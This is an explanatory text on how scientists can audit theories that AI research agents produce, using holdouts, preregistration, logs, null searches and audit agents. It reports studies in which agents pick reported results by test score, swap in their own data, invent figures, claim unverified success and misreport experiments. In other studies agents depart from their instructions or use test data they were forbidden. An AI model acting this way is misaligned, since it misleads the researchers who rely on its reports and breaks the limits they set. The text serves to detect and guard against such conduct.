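To test a model under new conditions, a scientist can hold out a whole region of the data instead of a random sample. For example, the agent might see only data from lower temperatures and then have to predict results at higher ones.

Measurements outside the range of the original data can distinguish two models far better. Suppose the 1,000 measurements are spaced evenly between $x$ = −1 and $x$ = 1, model A is a straight line, and model B is a fourth-degree polynomial whose improvement over A comes almost entirely from its fourth-degree part. The two predictions typically differ by about 0.11σ inside that range, but by about 4.6σ at $x$ = 1.5. Noise in the original data makes B's prediction at $x$ = 1.5 uncertain by about 1.5σ, but a few measurements there would still distinguish the models better than the original thousand.

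Hambardzumyan and colleagues used extrapolation to test a law about their own agent. It gives the average leaderboard position $P$ after $N$ copies of the agent have worked together for $t$ hours:

$$P = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1} \qquad\qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

They fitted α, β and γ to runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies using Gemini 3.0 Pro. They then switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and assumed that β would stay the same, since it should reflect how the copies cooperate and not which language model they use. They refitted α and γ using only runs with 1 or 2 copies, then predicted the results for 8 copies. The typical error was 3.6 points, about the size of the uncertainty in the measured averages.

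The average error hides a pattern. With the published parameter values and base-10 logarithms, the law predicts the following for 8 copies:

| Hours | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 71.7 |
| 24 | 82 | 81.5 |
| 72 | 87 | 83.1 |

The law's predictions are too low at the start and too high at the end, which suggests its dependence on time is slightly wrong for the newer model. A random split would probably not have revealed this, because the refitted parameters could have absorbed part of the error. The test also did not compare the law with other formulas. Another formula with three parameters might have predicted the 8-copy runs equally well, so the result is better evidence for using the law in planning than for its particular form.

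A model that fails an extrapolation test can still be useful. Many laws hold only within a range, and a straight line can describe a curve very well over a short stretch. The failure shows where the model stops working, so the scientist can report the model with that limit.

### Freshly collected data

New measurements solve the problem of reuse, because no earlier search can have adapted to them. If scientists collect them after the language model's training ends, the model cannot have memorised them either. Bertran and colleagues suggest such data as a more direct check on memorisation than their own experiments.

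In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested models on new data for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections. Bertran and colleagues report that Recht's team built the new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. So the old test sets were still useful for comparing models after years of reuse, even though the scores on them were too high.

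Two image classifiers can keep their ranking on new data even if both scores drop. The case for model B over model A is less secure because B fits only slightly better, and a change in measuring conditions could have a larger effect than that difference. The new data should therefore come from a second instrument where possible and include some conditions outside the original range. Before measuring, the scientist should record what each fitted model predicts and how much better B's predictions must be to count in its favor. Once the agent has seen the new measurements, they become part of its training data, so any model C it proposes in response must be tested on another fresh set.

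## How scientists can audit the result

An agent usually delivers its theory with a written report that describes the chosen model, how well it fits and why the agent chose it. Even if every statement in it is true, the report tends to leave out the models the agent tried and dropped, which scientists also need to know about to judge whether to believe the theory. To audit the result, scientists recover that history and then test the theory on evidence the agent did not select.

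### Why reading the report is not enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how far a stated belief can steer an agent's analysis. They took four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question they wrote two short statements of belief, one for each side, and gave each statement to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents on a question had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report.

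On all four questions, the agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same survey. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as they read their results and decided what to fit next, and again when they picked a model to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls.

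Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes. The agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008.

Reviewers found little wrong with the individual analyses. An AI reviewer running a different company's model passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%) as free of major methodological errors. Three statistically trained people rated each analysis in a sample of 40, and 31 analyses (78%) got a pass from at least two of the three. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the 78% is rough. The AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the reported model, about as detailed as a typical publication, and nothing about the other 99 models. Even if they judged each analysis correctly, they had no way to notice that the reported model had been selected from 100.

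Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested selection directly in two systems that run a whole machine-learning study and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system's selector five finished experiments, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores and left the others alone. A selector that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same experiments as before, but the choices changed sharply:

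| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore use test data to choose what to report, so the test score in the finished paper is not an independent check. The systems also sometimes replaced the data they had been given. In three runs, deliberately wrong labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% on data it had subsampled or generated itself. The papers did not always disclose the change in data.

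Newer agents can report their work more candidly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of language-model use for each. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents withdrew strong early claims when their own tests contradicted them. In one run, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

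However, the same agents gave up too easily. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests. One tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both agents' papers. This evidence is limited, because there were only two cases and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but a repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. An audit therefore has to cover the hypotheses the agent rejected as well as the claims it made.

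### Before the run: fixing the rules

An audit begins before the agent starts, when the scientist writes down the question, the space of candidate models, the criterion for choosing among them and the data to hold out. Depositing this plan publicly before collecting data is called preregistration.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies in which agents are the subjects, such as tests of whether language models share human biases, but most of it also suits studies in which agents analyse data. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompt, the limits on computation, the rules for excluding data and the test that will decide the question. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. If they plan to compare several variants, they list them all in advance and report them all afterwards.

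Fixing the question in advance achieves little on its own. When Miao and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate, a similar gap between the two sides remained, because the agents could still choose the controls, the sample and the statistical method. A scientist cannot list every formula an agent might invent, but can specify which symbols and software libraries it may use, how long a formula may be and how many models it may fit.

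Preregistration lets scientists detect whether a criterion or question changed after the results came in. It takes some planning time, and the plan can turn out to be poor. Vaccaro allows for this with staged plans, in which researchers state beforehand what they will do if a pilot study gives a certain result. Researchers may also depart from the plan if they disclose it, and can report unexpected results as exploratory findings.

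Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that such experiments need preregistration more, because they make it easier to try many versions and report only one. A harder problem is that a researcher can try many versions first and then preregister the one that worked best. The preregistration template asks for the history of pilot tests, but researchers can lie about it.

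A dated record helps a little. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports locking its protocols, prompts and stopping rules with hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone edits it. The research team kept these records itself, and the paper acknowledges that no outsider can confirm the order of events. A public registry would supply an independent date, but it could not show whether someone had searched the data before registering.

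### During the run: logging every model

Software that the agent cannot edit should record every model as the agent fits it, including models that crash. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum record: the candidates, how each one arose from earlier ones, their scores, the decisions to keep or reject them, any human intervention and the evidence for each claim. A record of only the winning model cannot show whether the evidence supported the choice or the agent was lucky, as *ProbeAudit* (2026) points out about agents that choose experiments.

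Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including selection on test scores, in sets of projects where half had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. But it flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a flaw, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

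Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested a fully logged search in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into one forecast. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. The set-up used four files: written instructions, a scoring program that the agent was not allowed to change, a script that it could edit, and a log with a row for every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the search three times from scratch, making 661 attempts in total.

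According to the log, the agents drifted from their instructions. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one existing method and had told the agent not to combine it with others. The method picks some of the forecasters and moves their weights closer to equal. The instructions also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. In the second run, the agent abandoned the method and built its own ranking of forecasters. Software can check which file an agent edited, but a person has to judge whether the script still does what the researcher meant.

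Keeping a log takes almost no effort, but reading one can take days. A log also leaves out anything that happened before logging began, such as an earlier conversation in which the scientist and the agent explored the same data.

### After the run: recounting and recomputing

The auditor can compare the agent's plan, the log of what it did and the report it wrote, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats as separate sources. A script can count the fitted models in the log and compare the number with the plan. In Shin's study, the budget was about 200 attempts per run, and the actual counts were 232, 228 and 201. The auditor should also look for tuned numbers that appear in the formula as fixed constants. Re-testing a few rejected candidates with more data guards against giving up too early, which Kirgis and colleagues observed.

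The count alone does not measure luck, because candidates overlap.

Next, the auditor fits the reported model again with separate code and checks every figure in the report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5 mini that removed half the connections of a small neural network and reported that the network's energy use was about 596 picojoules. In the agent's saved results, the figure was 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had halved it, assuming the missing connections would save energy. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the results passed verification.

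Recomputing a result takes seconds for a formula and perhaps days for a large neural network. It catches invented numbers and faulty scoring code but not selective reporting, because a hand-picked result can still be reproducible. This matters because *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two case studies from 2026 in which agents' reports were selective rather than invented.

### Null data, replay and the m-value

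To find out how much luck contributes to the search's result, the auditor runs the same agent on null data, which are simulated or shuffled data known to lack the effect. If the agent often finds an equally impressive result there, the original result is weak evidence. In the shuffled immigration data, for example, the gap of 0.008 came from the agents' choices and not from any real effect.

Each null dataset requires a complete search. Miao and colleagues ran 100 models in 15 minutes for about $1.68, so 200 null runs of that size would cost about $336. The test fails if the null data lack a flaw that the real data contain. For example, simulated measurements with independent noise would lack a calibration error shared by a whole session. Shuffling can preserve such patterns, as when Miao and colleagues shuffled whole sets of country figures and left the survey answers within each country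 and year unchanged.

In a replay, scientists run the agent again with the same instructions on resampled versions of the real data. If the agent proposes a different theory each time, the data do not single out the reported one.

Miao and colleagues propose another check, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. They call it the m-value. Let $t_0$ be the reported result and $T$ the result of an analysis drawn at random from those a competent analyst might have chosen. Then

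$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

A small m-value means that few reasonable analyses give a result as extreme in the same direction. To estimate m-values for the immigration question, the researchers ran 60 agents, a third of them with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 analyses that passed review. This cost about $100. One human analysis had found a strong negative effect, 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 66 of the 4,392 analyses were as negative. Of 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had chosen reasonable analyses at random.

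A small m-value means that an analysis is unusual compared with the agents' analyses, not that it is wrong. A team with a better method than any the agents tried would get a small m-value. The m-value also depends on the agents and prompts, although rebuilding the comparison with another company's agent left 93% of the human analyses on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

### Opening the holdout once

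The sealed holdout comes near the end because the auditor can use it only once. Shin's holdout covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, and Shin assembled it only after the searches had ended. The table gives the typical forecast error of each final method, divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement:

| | Data used in the search | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
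|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Better of the two published rules on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

All three runs beat the published rule during the search, but only two did so on the holdout, and their advantage over the simple average shrank by more than half. Run 3 looked better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. Most of Run 2's success came from the last step of its method, which corrects each forecast for the most recent error. When Shin removed that step, the holdout ratio rose from 0.811 to 0.990.

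Thirty-six quarters are too few to be sure about any of these results. A method no better than the simple average would do as well as Run 2 in about 13% of such tests. With revised growth figures, Run 3's ratio fell to 0.962. Shin also scored several methods on the same holdout and reports all the scores. Reporting only Run 2 would have been another round of selection.

A holdout requires either withholding some measurements from the search or spending time and money to collect new ones. It still does not reveal flaws shared by both datasets or anything the language model has memorized.

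### An experiment designed to refute the theory

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that more analysis of old data cannot replace an attempt to prove a theory wrong. To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that the symptom score fell by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D (95% interval 0.0023 to 0.0068), and the second estimated a rise of 0.0005 points.

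The two results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent's interval ran from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule that effect out. For any negative result, an auditor should therefore ask how large an effect the analysis could have detected.

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis, or another one, would look for alternative explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove the conclusion. Scientists have always known that they should do this but preferred to spend the time on their next paper, and agents make it much quicker. A system called POPPER already designs sequences of such tests and limits the overall rate of false positives. But it works only on stored databases, and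 Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that would give different results under rival theories. Until someone has run such an experiment, they would treat an agent's conclusion as a hypothesis.

Running a new experiment to test a hypothesis against rival theories is usually the most expensive step in an audit, and in some fields it is impossible. Economists, for example, cannot rerun a century of economic growth. Such an experiment also tests the hypothesis only against the rivals its designers thought of.

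### Auditing model B

Suppose the scientist had followed this procedure with the agent that proposed model B. The plan named model A as the default, allowed the agent to fit at most 40 models and chose AIC as the score. It set three conditions for replacing A:

- At most 5% of searches on null data may produce a lead as large as the winner's.
- The winner must have a lower misfit than A on 6,000 new measurements, which a colleague collects and keeps sealed.
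- The winner must survive an experiment outside the range of the original data.

The auditor recounts the models in the log and finds that 40 were fitted, and that B has five free parameters with no tuned constants hidden in its formula. Recomputing confirms the reported misfits and B's 6-point lead in AIC. The auditor then simulates 200 datasets from model A, runs the agent on each and counts how often the agent's chosen model leads A by 6 points or more. These runs cost about $130 at Miao and colleagues' price per model.

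A single attempt with three useless parameters matches B's gain in about 1 case in 135. The agent made 40 attempts, so B can meet the 5% condition only if those attempts overlapped so much that they were equivalent to at most about seven independent ones.

**Luck explains the gain.** The agent matches B's lead in 50 of the 200 null searches, about what 40 unrelated attempts would give. The scientist therefore keeps model A, saves the unused holdout for a later candidate, and records B as an idea that the present data cannot support.

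**B passes every test.** The agent matches the lead in only 8 null searches, or 4%, so the scientist opens the holdout. There, B should lead A by about 36 points if its effect is real, or trail by about 72 if it is noise, and chance shifts either figure by about 17 points. B leads by 30. The last test uses the earlier example, in which A is a straight line and B is a fourth-degree polynomial. Both were fitted between $x$ = −1 and $x$ = 1, and their predictions differ by 4.6σ at $x$ = 1.5. If A is right, the average of ten measurements at that point should fall within 0.7σ of A's prediction. If B is right, the average should fall between 1.7σ and 7.5σ away, on B's side, allowing for the uncertainty in B's prediction. It falls 4σ away, so the scientist decides to replace A with B for $x$ between −1 and 1.5. When refitted to all 7,000 measurements taken between −1 and 1, B should gain about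 66 points over A, well above BIC's penalty of 27.

**B predicts well but is not the law.** The null searches and the holdout favor B as before, but the mean of the ten measurements at $x$ = 1.5 is 5σ from A's prediction, on the opposite side from B's, so both models fail there. Scientists can use B for predictions between −1 and 1, where the evidence supports it, but neither model should be treated as the law. The agent can now search again, with a new holdout for the next candidate.

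If B had passed the null searches and then lost on the holdout, the scientist would also have kept A. Some models pass a 5% condition by chance, so the plan included a second test.

### When agents produce theories faster than people can read them

A careful audit of one theory may take a person days, while an agent can produce a new theory in 15 minutes. One response is to have other agents do much of the checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of its work in an organised record, which audit agents can search. The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. The agent scored 0.965 out of 1 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the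 share of flags that were correct.

The audit agents also helped human reviewers. Eight reviewers each had one hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper. The four with only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors, while the four who also had the records and an audit agent found an average of 3.5. One audit agent traced part of a protein model's success to a download of test data that the research agent had been told not to use. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds.

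The inserted errors contradicted the record, so an auditor could find them by comparing the report with the record. Queen and colleagues note that this does not measure whether the science is correct. Disorganised records were harder to audit. In one such case, the altered report left out a warning that the same validation data had been used for both selection and final evaluation, and all three audit agents missed the omission. An auditor built on the same language model as the research agent may share its mistakes, so a model from another company is a better choice.

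Scientists can also use automatic tests to choose which theories to read closely. Suppose agents deliver 1,000 theories, of which 50 are true, and each test passes 80% of true theories and 5% of false ones. Null searches would leave about 40 true theories and 48 false ones. A holdout for each survivor would then leave 32 true theories and about 2 false ones. The two tests would reject 18 true theories, and the null searches would cost about $336,000, at $336 each. If a flaw in the data affected both tests, many more false theories would pass.

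Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code of any study that an AI system carries out. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals ask for a runnable copy of the analysis, so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to refute its main claim. Neither measure would speed up the experiments. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a year that could refute a theory, it can settle at most ten theories a year that need such an experiment, however many its agents propose.
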